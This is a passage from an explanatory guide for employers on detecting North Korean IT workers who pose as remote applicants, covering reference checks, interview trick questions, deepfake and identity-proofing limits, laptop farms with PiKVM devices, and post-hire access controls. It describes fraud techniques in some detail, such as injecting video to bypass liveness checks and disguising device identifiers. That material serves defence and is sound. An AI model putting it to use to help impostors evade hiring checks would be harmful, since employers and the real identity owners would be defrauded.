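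The more applications an impostor sends, the more likely duplicates become. Each operative in Nisos' cell ran between one and four invented applicants at a time. If the operatives kept the same ones throughout, each invented applicant sent at least 1,900 applications. A job site or a large employer has a good chance of seeing the same details twice, while a small firm with one vacancy may see them only once. Former impostors are also worth including in the search. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that operatives often reapply under new names to a company that has dismissed them, with inside knowledge of what it wants. The guide adds that privacy law may restrict this kind of monitoring.

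### Past employers and references

The FBI (2025) advises employers to confirm past jobs and degrees directly with the companies and universities. The recruiter should find the phone number independently, because a number on the résumé may lead to an accomplice. To check whether a company has a record of the job, the recruiter can call its main switchboard and ask for the personnel department.

Even an honest and well-informed former employer can confirm only that someone with the applicant's name worked there. Losowsky happened to know someone at a company on one applicant's résumé, who confirmed the job and highly recommended the man. After a strange interview, Losowsky sent the contact a screenshot and learned that the person on the call was not the man the company had hired.

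A failed confirmation does not prove that an applicant lied. Socure asked staff who had been at Meta when Anthony claimed to work there, and none knew him. But a few colleagues at a company that large might not know a genuine former employee either, so the personnel department's answer is better evidence. Several of Losowsky's applicants named a firm whose web address led nowhere and which seemed to exist only on LinkedIn. Others said confidentiality agreements prevented them from discussing their work. Genuine applicants may also have signed such agreements or worked for firms that have closed, and they may be able to offer a contract, a tax record or a former client instead.

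These calls can take half an hour or more per applicant, plus days of waiting, so they suit a shortlist. An honest applicant can lose their job if a recruiter calls their current employer, so the recruiter should ask permission first or wait until there is an offer.

References are weaker evidence than a company's own records because the applicant chooses who gives them. In the cell that Nisos investigated, operatives used their false identities to confirm one another's employment and give references. A routine reference check establishes that the referee answers, knows the applicant and confirms the story, all of which another member of the cell could do. Three references from the same cell are therefore no stronger evidence than one. A recruiter can avoid the cell by calling the company independently and asking for the applicant's former manager or a colleague the applicant did not name.

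Routine background checks failed because they never compared the applicant with the person whose records they checked. Operatives bought identity details and accounts for $20 to $200 an item, and tested some of the details before using them. The details usually belonged to real people, so a check correctly found that the person existed and had the right records. The price is no deterrent, since $200 is less than a day's pay in a $55,000 job.

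Nisos recommends comparing an applicant's details with several independent sources that nobody can fabricate after the event. An old graduation list or conference programme would qualify. These checks work well against invented people but much less well against stolen or borrowed identities, because the real owner may have attended the conference. Flare describes Westerners who lend their identities to North Korean workers and help them through background checks in return for a share of the salary. The checks also put people with little public history at a disadvantage.

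### Legal limits on screening

American employers face legal risks if they screen applicants too little or carelessly. US sanctions law can penalise a company for unknowingly paying a North Korean worker. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employment decisions based on national origin or race, and the Immigration and Nationality Act restricts discrimination by citizenship status. Welling and colleagues advise employers to apply the same checks to all applicants for similar roles and to record the reasons for each decision.

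Suspicion of an applicant should be based on facts such as conflicting identity data or an unexplained location. It is not lawful to rely instead on an accent, a surname or an assumption about ethnicity. These are also poor evidence, as Little pointed out about Anthony, whose accent did not seem to fit his Italian-sounding surname or home town. Impostors could choose names that suit their accents, while honest people with unexpected accents would remain under suspicion.

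Employers also can't protect themselves by demanding extra documents from applicants who seem foreign. Welling and colleagues warn against asking for more paperwork than the employment eligibility rules require or imposing "U.S. citizen only" conditions without a legal basis.

A check applied to everyone can still affect some groups more than others. A rule against new phone numbers will flag many recent immigrants, and some text detectors will wrongly flag many non-native writers. Welling and colleagues recommend training recruiters so that fraud checks do not fall disproportionately on protected groups. An employer can test for this problem by comparing how often each check flags people in different groups and how often those flags are correct. If a check rarely finds a fake application but often delays immigrants, the employer has little reason to keep it.

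The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Software that scores applications for signs of fraud is probably high-risk too if an employer uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The Act requires suppliers to manage risks, check their data for bias and document the system's accuracy. Employers must tell applicants that they are using the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027.

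## Checking the person in a live interview

A live interview is often the first time anyone at the company sees the applicant. The interviewer can compare the applicant with the person whose records the background check found, a step that routine checks leave out. But an interview can go well and still mislead the employer in three ways. AI may have replaced the applicant's face or voice. The face may be real while the answers come from an AI tool or a hidden helper. Or the applicant may be a stand-in who then leaves the job to someone else.

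### Which check catches which problem

Investigators have found all three problems in the North Korean scheme. According to Biometric Update, the security company ESET discovered workers who used face swapping on live video to look like the person they were impersonating. Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026) reports applicants pasting the interviewer's questions into ChatGPT during the call and reading the answers back word for word. Nisos' *DPRK Remote Worker Fraud* describes technical interviews in which a more skilled person works off camera while the candidate on screen talks.

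Fake applicants seem to use stand-ins in interviews because checks on faces have improved. *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (Hong, 2026), a Korean summary of an NBC News story, reports that North Korean teams have recruited at least 14 Iranians since 2024 to sit interviews for them, and offered some of these recruits $500 a month. At least two of the recruits received formal job offers from American companies.

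Some cells also divide the work among their own members. For *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, McKenzie (2026) gained access to one cell's internal chat and found that the cell had "callers", chosen for their spoken English, and developers who did the technical work. One new caller had no technical skills and had never been to an interview, but within days the cell had booked her a meeting with a client's chief executive.

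The table shows what each check can catch when it works.

| Check | Replaced face or voice | Answers from AI or a helper | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a movement on camera | Sometimes | No | No |
| Deepfake-detection software | Sometimes | No | No |
| Remote identity proofing | Often, if it also checks where the video comes from | No | Only one who uses another person's identity |
| Unexpected questions | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
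| A supervised live task | No | Often | No |
| Meeting in person | Yes | Usually | Only if someone later compares the worker with the person they met |
| Saving a picture for later comparison | No | No | Yes, if a different person turns up for work |

### The Nisos applicant and the hurricane

In June 2025, a man who said he lived in Palm Beach Gardens, Florida, applied for a remote job as a lead AI architect. His application led Nisos to the cell described earlier. NBC News' *He was a perfect hire* (2026) calls him Jo. His résumé repeated phrases from the advert and claimed years of experience with tools that had not existed for that long. His email address was new, and he could have registered his internet-based phone number from anywhere. Nisos also found three résumés online under his name, which together listed two universities and many different employers.

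Jared Hudson, Nisos' chief technology officer, held the first interview. He noticed unusually long pauses and thought Jo was reading out AI-generated answers. Magen Gicinto, the chief people officer, held the second on 24 June. Jo wore the same shirt as before, and his eyes drifted to the left whenever she asked a question. Gicinto then brought up a recent "Hurricane George" and asked how his house had fared. According to Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026), he looked at another screen and began, "How can I say?" He had started other answers the same way when he couldn't have scripted a reply. A few minutes later, he was asked to share his screen and left the call.

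Published accounts differ on whether the storm was real. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* dates it to 1998 but also calls it "fabricated", and Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* says that Nisos invented it. Both are partly right, because a hurricane called Georges, with an *s*, hit the Florida Keys in September 1998, but none hit Florida in June 2025. The test depended only on the second fact, which anyone living in Palm Beach Gardens would have known.

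The accounts also differ on what Jo replied. In one Nisos post he mentions minor rain and wind, while in another, *Hiring an Insider Threat…On Purpose*, he describes damage and local disruption. According to NBC News, he said his home was fine. The difference matters because an honest applicant might say "we were fine" out of politeness, assuming the interviewer had mixed up the name of a storm, but would not describe damage from a hurricane that never came.

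To get more evidence than his answer about the storm, Nisos made Jo a fake job offer and sent him a laptop with monitoring software. This led to a laptop farm, a house where an accomplice kept employers' laptops running for workers elsewhere. The interviewers were therefore probably right about Jo. But this evidence can't show how often honest applicants look away, pause or humour an interviewer, and both interviewers already had reasons to suspect Jo before Gicinto asked about the storm.

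Gicinto writes that a hiring team could easily have taken Jo's glances and pauses for nerves. With most applicants, that would be correct. People also look at notes or a second monitor. Someone interviewing in a second language may well say "how can I say" while searching for a word, and many autistic people avoid eye contact. An interviewer who notices these things can ask a follow-up question, but should not count them against the applicant.

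### Why trick questions work, and why they wear out

Someone who lives in Palm Beach Gardens can easily say what the weather was like last week. An impostor has to look it up or guess within a few seconds, on camera, and an AI tool may accept the false premise and invent an answer. A good question is like one of Spence's signals because it is much easier for genuine applicants to answer than for impostors. This Week in Security's *This quick question can still expose North Korean spies in an instant* suggests asking applicants what they like doing in the town where they claim to live. Welling and colleagues recommend similar "soft" questions about location and work history because these are hard to script.

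A question that impostors find hard to answer becomes easier once they expect it, as happened when employers began asking applicants to insult Kim Jong Un. In April 2025 Harrison Leggio, who cofounded the cryptocurrency company g8keep, told Fortune (2025) that he asked applicants to say something negative about Kim before he arranged a call. He said suspected North Koreans usually panicked and blocked him, and called the test seemingly "foolproof".

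Four months later, a researcher who goes by SttyK told a security conference in Las Vegas that the trick no longer worked, because the workers had noticed it and adapted. Gerut (2025), in *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys…*, also spoke to Hyun-Seung Lee, a defector who had known some of the workers years earlier. Lee thought the question might still expose some of them, since he still reacts emotionally to hearing Kim insulted. This Week in Security also cites a more recent case in which the journalist Laura Shin used the question to expose an applicant during an interview.

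These accounts are consistent if the question still catches some impostors but fewer than before. None of them gives a rate, so the refusal rates here are invented. Suppose nine in ten impostors refuse to answer, and so does one in ten honest applicants, who may find the question bizarre or prefer not to discuss politics at work. In a pool where 1 in 343 applicants is fake, a refusal raises the chance that an applicant is fake to 1 in 39. If impostors prepare and only two in ten refuse, a refusal raises it only to 1 in 172. An answer then offers almost no reassurance, because the chance is still 1 in 386.

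The question is even less useful against stand-ins, since an Iranian or American paid to take the interview has no particular reason to fear insulting Kim. Asking it only of applicants who look East Asian also treats people differently because of their apparent origin, which could lead to a discrimination claim.

An employer can keep the general method and change the questions each time. The best new questions come from the applicant's own account. An engineer who says she made a system faster should be able to explain what she tried first, why it failed and who disagreed with her. AI can make up such a story, but the interviewer can return to each invented detail later or check it with a former colleague. "Tell me about yourself" is much less useful because applicants can prepare the answer in advance. The cell that McKenzie observed had used ChatGPT to write one invented applicant's whole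 biography, including a timed five-minute introduction for interviews.

A short task on a shared screen is a more direct test for hidden help. Gerut cites a 2025 report in which the AI company Anthropic concluded that North Korean workers who had used its model Claude did not seem able to write code or communicate professionally without it. A supervised task without AI would probably have exposed them, though it would not catch a skilled stand-in. It may also be a poor test of the job if the company's own staff use AI all day. The employer should say beforehand which tools the applicant may use. It should also offer another format to people who rely on captions or a screen reader, since sharing a screen may reveal a disability.

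### Spotting a replaced face or voice

People are poor at recognising deepfakes. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers and found that people's judgements were correct about 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For video, the figure was about 57%. Suppose an interviewer correctly flags 57% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 43% of genuine faces. If 1 in 343 applicants uses a deepfake, the chance that a flagged applicant is using one is still only about 1 in 260.

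Software can do better, but laboratory results don't reliably predict how well it works elsewhere. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested openly available detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from genuine material, scores were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier research collections. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as human forensic analysts. One likely reason for the drop is that detectors learn the traces left by the generators in their training material, and newer generators leave different ones.

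Both studies predate the generators of 2026, and neither tested job interviews. An employer considering a detector should ask the seller for more than a single accuracy figure. The employer needs results on recent deepfakes in ordinary video calls, where compression removes much of the fine detail, and the false positive rate on genuine callers with cheap cameras and poor connections.

In July 2025, the FBI suggested asking applicants to wave a hand in front of their face. Face-swapping software has to redraw the face as the hand crosses it, and the FBI says this may cause visible glitches. Because it may not, a smooth wave is only weak evidence that the face is real. A glitch doesn't prove the face is fake, because a bad connection can also distort the picture. The interviewer can ask the applicant to repeat the movement or rejoin from another device. An applicant who can't raise a hand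 can turn their head instead.

The FBI also advises interviewers to ask for an unobscured background and to have applicants point the camera out of a window while answering questions about where they are. These steps check location, not identity, so a stand-in who lives in the right city will pass. An unobscured background also shows the inside of the applicant's home, which may reveal their religion, their family or an illness. Asking only for the window view, at the final interview, gives the employer most of what it needs and exposes less.

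### How remote identity proofing works

Identity proofing links the person on the screen to an official identity. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide it into working out which person the applicant claims to be, confirming that the evidence is genuine, and confirming that it belongs to the applicant. A company that offers the service remotely would typically go through these steps:

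1. The applicant enters a name, date of birth and address, and photographs an identity document.
2. The provider examines the document. If it has a chip, as most passports do, a phone can read the chip, and the issuing government's digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the data. Otherwise the provider can compare the details with the issuer's records or another reliable source.
3. Software or a trained person compares the applicant's face with the photograph on the document or chip.
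4. A liveness check tests whether the camera is seeing a person who is present, and not a photograph, a recording or a mask.

Someone with a stolen passport can pass step 2 because the passport is genuine, so the face match and liveness check have to stop them.

Many liveness checks look for physical signs of a fake, such as the flatness of a photograph or the edge of a screen, and assume that the video comes from the camera. NHI Mgmt Group explains that this assumption fails when an attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false video into the system. The software then receives a moving face with no mask or screen to detect. To prevent this, the provider also has to check where the video came from, for example by testing whether a real camera on an unaltered device produced it. An employer can't do that in an ordinary video interview, because the applicant controls both the camera and the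 computer.

NIST's guidelines set three levels of assurance. NIST wrote them for federal agencies, but a private employer can use them to judge what a provider is selling.

- At level 1, the provider checks the applicant's details against reliable sources and takes some steps to connect them to the applicant. This is meant to stop automated attacks and invented identities.
- Level 2 requires more evidence and stricter checks, to protect against basic forgery and stolen documents. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, says that providers who do this remotely without a live agent must test for physical fakes and also analyse images for signs of AI generation.
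- At level 3, a trained agent deals with the applicant at a site the provider controls, and collects at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint or a facial image.

No remote check from the applicant's own home can reach level 3, however good its software. "Liveness detection" may detect only masks and screens, so an employer should ask a provider whether its product also detects video that never came from a camera, and who has tested it.

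Even level 3 offers little protection against people who lend out their identities. Gerut describes a Maryland man, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, who pleaded guilty to charges that he let North Korean workers use his identity to get 13 jobs. If someone like Vong shows his own driver's licence to the camera, he will pass the check because the licence is genuine, his face matches it and he is alive and present, even though someone else will do the job.

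An identity check also can't show who attended an interview on another day. It is most useful at the start of the final interview, on the same call, so that the person who passes it is the one who answers the questions. Welling and colleagues recommend live interviews on camera with a government photo ID for remote IT and other sensitive jobs.

American employers have to be careful about which documents they demand. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) mentions requiring a US passport as one way to hinder impostors, but Welling and colleagues warn against insisting on particular documents when checking whether someone is allowed to work. About half of Americans have no passport, and many lawful workers can't get one because they are not citizens. Accepting any of several strong documents avoids shutting these people out.

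### What a meeting in person adds

Meeting an applicant in person rules out a face swap and makes it much harder for them to get hidden help. Tilo (2026) reports in *Face-to-face interviews urged amid threat of North Korean posers* that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre recommended in-person meetings after a local business hired a North Korean contractor with false identity documents. When the business dismissed him and refused to pay, he threatened to release commercially sensitive information.

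The United States and ten other countries gave similar advice in a joint alert on North Korean IT workers on 31 July 2026. The other signatories include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to Baker McKenzie. They urge online job platforms to strengthen their identity checks, for example through in-person interviews. For people who are hiring, the alert lists warning signs such as refusing video calls, not matching the photo ID and offering to work for less than the market rate. Another sign is that the person using an account seems to change with the time of day, because several workers share it. Some of these signs have innocent explanations, since new freelancers often charge little and people with slow connections may avoid video. Under the alert, a combination of signs is reason to suspect that someone may be a North Korean IT worker, but it isn't proof.

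According to the same alert, North Korean workers increasingly use stand-ins for interviews and even for meetings in person. In October 2026 the FBI added that the workers pay Americans to appear on camera, provide urine samples and submit fingerprints. This weakens the FBI's July 2025 advice to verify identity by requiring drug tests or fingerprinting in person. A stand-in who attends the appointment will give their own fingerprints, so the prints are useful only if someone checks the person's identity at the appointment and later confirms that the same person is doing the work.

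In-person meetings still make fraud more expensive. An operative in China can take several video interviews a day, but has to find and pay a suitable accomplice for each meeting in Ohio, and the accomplice risks prosecution. A cell that relies on thousands of low-effort applications can't easily arrange this for every interview.

Whether a meeting is worth the money depends on how many finalists are impostors. Suppose a meeting costs $500, hiring an impostor costs $50,000, and the meeting would expose any impostor. If 1 in 47 finalists is fake, the meeting prevents an average loss of about $1,060 per finalist, more than twice its cost. If 1 in 343 is fake, it prevents an average loss of only about $150. Pindrop's two rates are for applicants, so the share among finalists could be higher or lower. The meeting is worth less if some impostors send stand-ins, and more if the job gives access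 to customer data or money.

The burden on applicants is harder to see. A day's travel may be impossible for someone who cares for a relative, can't easily leave home, or lives abroad and would need a visa. People in these situations are often the ones who look for remote work. Tilo points out that in-person interviews can't work for every remote job. An employer can limit in-person interviews to finalists for sensitive jobs, pay for the travel, or send a colleague who lives nearby to meet the applicant.

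### Digital credentials, privacy and access

Digital identity credentials may eventually make remote checks easier. A driver's licence on a phone, for example, can carry the issuer's digital signature, so an employer's software can confirm in seconds that the data are genuine, and nobody has to judge a photograph of a plastic card. Some credentials also let people share only what the employer needs, such as a name and photograph, without revealing their address or licence number.

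A valid signature doesn't show who is holding the phone. Establishing that still requires a face match or some other link to the owner, and an owner who rents out their identity can supply that too. Digital credentials also don't help applicants whose government doesn't issue them or who don't have a suitable phone. For now, an employer that accepts only digital credentials would turn away many honest people. Accepting them alongside physical documents gives applicants a more private option at little extra cost.

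Face matching creates a privacy risk because the software turns a face into measurements that can identify the person elsewhere, and people can't change their face after a leak as they would a password. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to biometric data that companies use to identify people. Consent may not be enough under the EU rules, because it must be freely given, and applicants who want the job may feel unable to refuse. An employer can reduce the risk by having the provider report only whether the applicant passed and delete the measurements soon afterwards.

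Some genuine applicants will fail an automated check or be unable to take it. A liveness check that tells people to follow a moving dot excludes many blind applicants. A recent name change can leave someone with genuine documents in two different names. NIST's guidelines recommend that providers accept several kinds of evidence and offer more than one way to verify identity. They also describe "trusted referees", trained staff who handle cases that the standard process can't. An employer could provide this through a supervised video call with a person who examines other documents. An applicant who fails the automated check should get that call before anyone treats the failure as a sign of fraud.

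Saving a picture of the applicant is much simpler and needs no face-matching software. The FBI advises employers to capture images of applicants in video meetings, because sometimes one person passes the interview and another does the work. A manager who took part in the interview can compare the picture with the new employee on the first day. Pictures can also reveal when one person holds several jobs. Gerut reports that one company thought it had hired three people, but a single North Korean man was posing as all three, using the same photograph with different hair. The employer should tell applicants that it keeps a picture and why, and delete the pictures of those it doesn't hire once it no longer needs them.

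## Checking after the offer

Some of the best evidence about a new hire appears only after the person has the job. Before then, nearly everything the employer sees comes from the applicant. Afterwards, the new hire has to provide an address for the laptop and a bank account for the salary, and has to work on a machine whose logs the employer can read. An impostor abroad can use AI to rewrite a résumé in seconds, but still needs someone at a real house to accept the laptop.

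A delivery receipt shows that someone took the parcel, and a login record shows where the laptop was, but neither shows who was typing. Organised impostors exploit this by keeping the laptop in one country while the worker controls it from another.

Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes the security company's investigations of five suspected North Korean employees in 2026. Three worked for an Australian healthcare company, one for a financial services firm, and one in sales and marketing at another business. Employers who were already suspicious brought four of the cases to Huntress, which found the fifth itself. Huntress judged all five likely to be North Korean workers, but these are an investigator's conclusions, not court findings.

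### Comparing papers across people

In February 2026, the Australian company suspected that three employees were North Koreans posing as Chinese. Two of them had photographs of a passport, an identity card and an electricity bill in their online work storage, apparently from when they joined. Each set looked plausible at first glance. When Huntress put them side by side, it found that:

- Both passports came from Shenzhen, with issue dates one day apart.
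- Someone had photographed the passports eight minutes apart. All the document photographs came from the same model of iPhone, with its clock set three hours ahead of UTC. China is eight hours ahead.
- Both identity cards had the same issuing police station, the same validity dates and the same damage on the back.
- Both employees gave addresses on the same street.
- Both electricity bills had "dlutter" where the template said "clutter" and "hassic" where it said "hassle". Both also contained links to an Arizona power company.

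Some of this could be innocent. Two friends from the same street might apply for passports together, and one might photograph both sets of papers. The matching police station, dates and damage count as only one coincidence, because all three appear on the back of the card and Huntress thinks both employees used the same card. But honest friends would each have their own card, and a Chinese power company has no reason to link to a power company in Arizona. Anyone who read just one of the bills closely could have noticed the links.

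An employer can make this comparison in a few minutes using papers it already holds. The comparison is most useful for people who joined at about the same time or recommended one another. The eleven-country alert from July 2026 similarly advises job platforms to look for several accounts that use the same identity document.

The photograph's metadata, the hidden details stored in the file, can also help. In *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*, Eldritch and García describe setting up a fake cryptocurrency company, Ballena Azul, and hiring three developers through a man they believed recruited for the North Korean scheme. One developer, "Angelo", said he lived in Texas but sent a California driver's licence. The metadata showed that someone had processed the image with Gemini, Google's AI model. Another, "Lucas", sent a New York licence in a different name. The metadata showed that the image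 was an authentic iPhone photograph, which the researchers think had leaked from the licence's real owner.

Metadata can show that an image was edited, but an unedited photograph may still show someone else's licence. Missing metadata means little, because many apps remove it when people send a picture. An honest employee may have used an AI tool to straighten or sharpen a scan, so the employer should ask for the original before drawing conclusions.

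Checking document numbers would not have exposed Huntress' sales worker, who had started 13 days earlier, because the numbers were valid and probably belonged to a real person. Someone had altered the photograph. The name, birth date and location matched those of a person whose arrest photograph the police had published, but the faces were different. Employers can't count on finding such a photograph, because few people have one published. Remote identity proofing is more dependable if it compares the person's face with the photograph held by the document's issuer.

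### Delivering the laptop

Employers can learn more from the delivery of a work laptop if they control how it happens. Welling and colleagues suggest sending laptops only to verified addresses, where the recipient has to show photo ID, or having a team member hand them over in person. One warning sign they list is a new hire asking to have the laptop shipped elsewhere. The new hire may just be moving house or staying with relatives, so the employer should ask for the reason before treating the request as suspicious.

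Checking photo ID when the laptop is delivered will stop an accomplice who has no document in the employee's name, but it won't stop one who has a good forgery or who has lent the worker their own identity. If a colleague hands over the laptop, they can also compare the recipient with the picture from the interview.

If the laptop reaches an accomplice, it may end up in a laptop farm like the one Nisos traced. The employer's logs then show an ordinary American internet connection, even though the worker is abroad. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes an Ohio man who allegedly kept about two dozen company laptops online, installed remote-access software on them and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names. Prosecutors named him as a co-conspirator but did not charge him. They say the wider group held jobs at more than 70 companies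 and collected about $3 million.

Laptop farms have become harder to spot from their internet addresses. The FBI says that North Korean workers now use more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that one raid does less damage. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices, an average of fewer than five per home. A job platform might notice two dozen workers at one address, but two or three could be a family or housemates.

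### From shipment to remote control

A Huntress case at a financial services firm shows how a laptop can end up in a laptop farm. Another security company had warned the firm about a new employee. Huntress installed its monitoring software on the laptop about a week after the main events, which it reconstructed from traces that Windows had already stored.

| Date and time (UTC) | What the traces show |
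|---|---|
| 24 July | An IT contractor sets up the laptop |
| 27 July | The employee's account logs in to company services |
| 31 July, 04:16 | The laptop connects to a travel router and stays connected for many hours |
| 31 July, 16:51 | It connects to a home wireless network |
| 31 July, 20:14 | The user resets the account password |
| 31 July, 21:12 | Someone plugs in a remote-control device |
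| 31 July, 21:26 | The laptop switches to a wired connection and never uses wireless again |
| 3 August, 12:03 | The user looks up the laptop's public internet address, minutes before a Zoom meeting |
| 3 August, 21:29 | The user downloads a picture that someone else uploaded less than four minutes earlier |
| 4 August, 22:36 | Someone connects a video capture card |

Huntress thinks the laptop was delivered on 27 July and that someone later carried it to a second location and kept it online with the travel router. That part is uncertain, since an honest employee might also take a new laptop on a trip. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for the remote-control device, which someone attached four hours and 21 minutes after the laptop first joined the home network.

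The device, a PiKVM, connects to a laptop in place of a monitor, keyboard and mouse. It sends the screen image over the internet and passes back the remote user's typing and mouse movements. It works even before Windows starts and needs no program on the laptop, so a security check that looks for remote-desktop software will not find it.

Windows records the hardware people plug in, and in this case the record included the name PiKVM. An IT department can set an alert for that name in event 6416, the log entry Windows creates for new devices. The record also included the capture card's name. The card appears to the laptop as a webcam, so someone can show video from elsewhere in a meeting as if it came from the laptop's own camera.

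Device names are becoming less reliable. According to Otto, the security company CrowdStrike has seen North Korean workers disguise device identifiers since May 2026, for example by making a capture card look like an ordinary webcam. An alert that looks for known product names will miss a disguised device, so a log without those names is only weak evidence that no such device was used.

Both devices have legitimate uses. IT staff use remote-control hardware to manage distant machines, and people use capture cards to connect better cameras. Huntress doesn't treat the capture card alone as evidence of a North Korean worker. Finding both devices on a newly delivered work laptop is stronger evidence. Huntress found the sales worker by searching other customers' machines for the two devices. It doesn't report how many legitimate users the search also flagged, so the false positive rate is unknown.

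The picture the employee downloaded on 3 August was an altered photograph from someone else's profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The firm also told Huntress that the employee had refused to show the room and was reluctant to appear on camera. Many honest people dislike showing their homes, so this is weaker evidence than the altered picture.

An employer can test for a laptop farm more directly by asking the employee to join a call from a phone and show their face, then the laptop, its serial number and whatever is plugged into it. The call shows whether the employee and the laptop are in the same place, and reveals very little of the home. An accomplice could hold up the laptop instead, but would have to look like the person who was interviewed.

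### Weak signs in the first weeks

The Australian investigation also found that all three accounts used Astrill, a VPN service that investigators often find in North Korean cases, and other services that disguise a user's location. Less than half of the accounts' activity fell within expected business hours, and it peaked at midnight UTC. That is 9 a.m. in North Korea, but also 8 a.m. in China and mid-morning in Sydney, so the peak would fit an honest employee just as well.

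Honest staff can produce many of the signs that Huntress found:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| A VPN | Privacy, or safer use of public Wi-Fi | Whether other records agree on where the person is |
| Odd hours | Childcare, illness or colleagues in another time zone | The hours agreed with the manager |
| A travel router | A hotel stay, a house move or poor Wi-Fi | Where the laptop should have been that day |
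| Microphone tests | Nerves before a first meeting | Nothing, unless stronger signs appear |
| Translation or pronunciation tools | Working in a second language | Nothing, unless stronger signs appear |

The FBI warns that aggressive controls against North Korean workers carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees. It recommends looking for several signs that are innocent individually but suspicious together. The signs also need to be independent, because an employee who travels a lot may use a VPN and a travel router and keep odd hours simply because of the travel.

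The relevant records are often in different departments. Personnel staff have the identity papers, IT has the device logs, payroll has the bank details, and the manager knows whether the employee avoids the camera. The FBI advises these teams to work together. If payroll notices that two employees have the same bank account, for instance, IT can check whether their laptops also share an internet address. The two employees could be a couple who live together, so a match justifies asking questions but doesn't prove fraud.

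Some behaviour breaks security rules no matter who does it. Huntress' sales worker had posted links to weekly Zoom meetings, with their passwords, on a public website. An employer can act on that without deciding whether the employee is North Korean.

Ballena Azul gave its three hires virtual desktops, which are computers on a server that people use from their own machines. ANY.RUN, a security company that published the account, provided the desktops, and the researchers recorded nearly everything the hires did. On the first day, the hires looked up the desktops' technical details and checked where the desktops appeared to be. Angelo then installed remote-desktop software and linked his own Google account to the machine, which exposed his stored data to the researchers.

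The team also used a website to share the one-time codes that many companies require at login, so a correct code doesn't show that the employee is the one logging in.

The hires relied heavily on ChatGPT and struggled with basic tasks, but this is little help in recognising an impostor. The researchers deliberately caused network failures and made the mouse cursor disappear, so a genuine junior developer might have struggled too, and they had no honest hires for comparison.

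Good work doesn't prove that the person hired is doing it, either. The FBI says North Korean workers increasingly take a job and then pay freelancers, often in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, a fraction of the salary to do the work. A manager can test for this by asking the employee on a call to explain a recent decision.

### Limiting what a new hire can reach

All these checks miss some impostors, so employers also need to limit the damage one can do. Fox News' *North Korea’s fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike finds one or two suspected cases a day. The company has seen workers at valuable targets hand their access to teams that specialise in malicious software, though its executive did not say whether those teams stole anything.

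Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns* describes a contractor who started work in mid-2024, copied company data almost immediately and later demanded a ransom. A probation period with full access would not have prevented the theft.

The reliable protection is to keep new hires from opening sensitive material they don't need, because blocking downloads doesn't prevent screen recording. According to the FBI, most North Korean IT workers have to record their screens so that their superiors can track their work. They record on their own equipment, possibly several connections away from the employer's laptop. A virtual desktop keeps files on the company's servers, but it can't stop a distant worker from recording the screen.

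A new developer can start with test data and one project's code, and get more access as the work requires. SC Media reports that the FBI also recommends restricting remote-desktop programs and disabling local administrator accounts, which let users change a machine's settings and install software. These limits slow down honest newcomers, who may have to wait for permission to do ordinary tasks. They are fairer if they apply to everyone in the same role and someone answers requests quickly.

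Another employee should review a new developer's code before it goes live, and that reviewer must be independent of the developer. At Ballena Azul, Angelo recommended "Jack", who recommended Lucas. If a real company had hired them and let them approve one another's work, code review would not have protected it.

### What to do about a suspicion

An employer with specific grounds for suspicion needs to act before confronting the employee, because a warning gives an impostor time to copy files or destroy evidence. The employer also needs to avoid punishing someone who has an innocent explanation.

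1. **Preserve the evidence.** IT should save the login, file and device logs before anyone resets the account or wipes the laptop. The FBI also recommends using security software to capture activity on the suspect's device. This may reveal more about the scheme, but the employer shouldn't leave sensitive files within reach while it watches.
2. **Limit access in proportion to the evidence.** An unexplained VPN may justify only a closer look at the logs. A hidden remote-control device and an altered photograph justify closing the account the same day, including any sessions that are still logged in.
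3. **Hear the employee.** The employer should describe the specific facts and ask for an explanation that it can check, such as a travel booking for the week when the router appeared. It should offer a meeting in person or a call in an accessible format, and someone other than the accuser should judge the answer.
4. **Decide and report.** Welling and colleagues say employers can generally suspend or dismiss someone over suspected identity fraud or unauthorised access, subject to contracts and company policy. Their advice on screening, to treat people alike and record the reasons, applies here too. An American employer can report the case to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and may have to notify people whose data the worker opened.

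Pay is difficult because US sanctions generally forbid paying a North Korean worker, while state laws set deadlines for final wages. Welling and colleagues suggest taking legal advice before paying anything and possibly holding the money in a separate account. An innocent employee may go without wages in the meantime, so the employer should finish the investigation quickly.

Employers should also expect threats. Greig reports that some workers, once discovered, have demanded large sums and threatened to leak company data, while others have threatened violence or hired Americans to intimidate companies in person. Otto says former managers have also received threats. A worker may also present a demand as a claim for severance pay. The employer should warn the manager and reception staff beforehand, choose one person to handle all messages, and call the police about any physical threat. The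 saved logs can help the employer judge whether the worker has the data, although they won't show everything that a screen recording captured.

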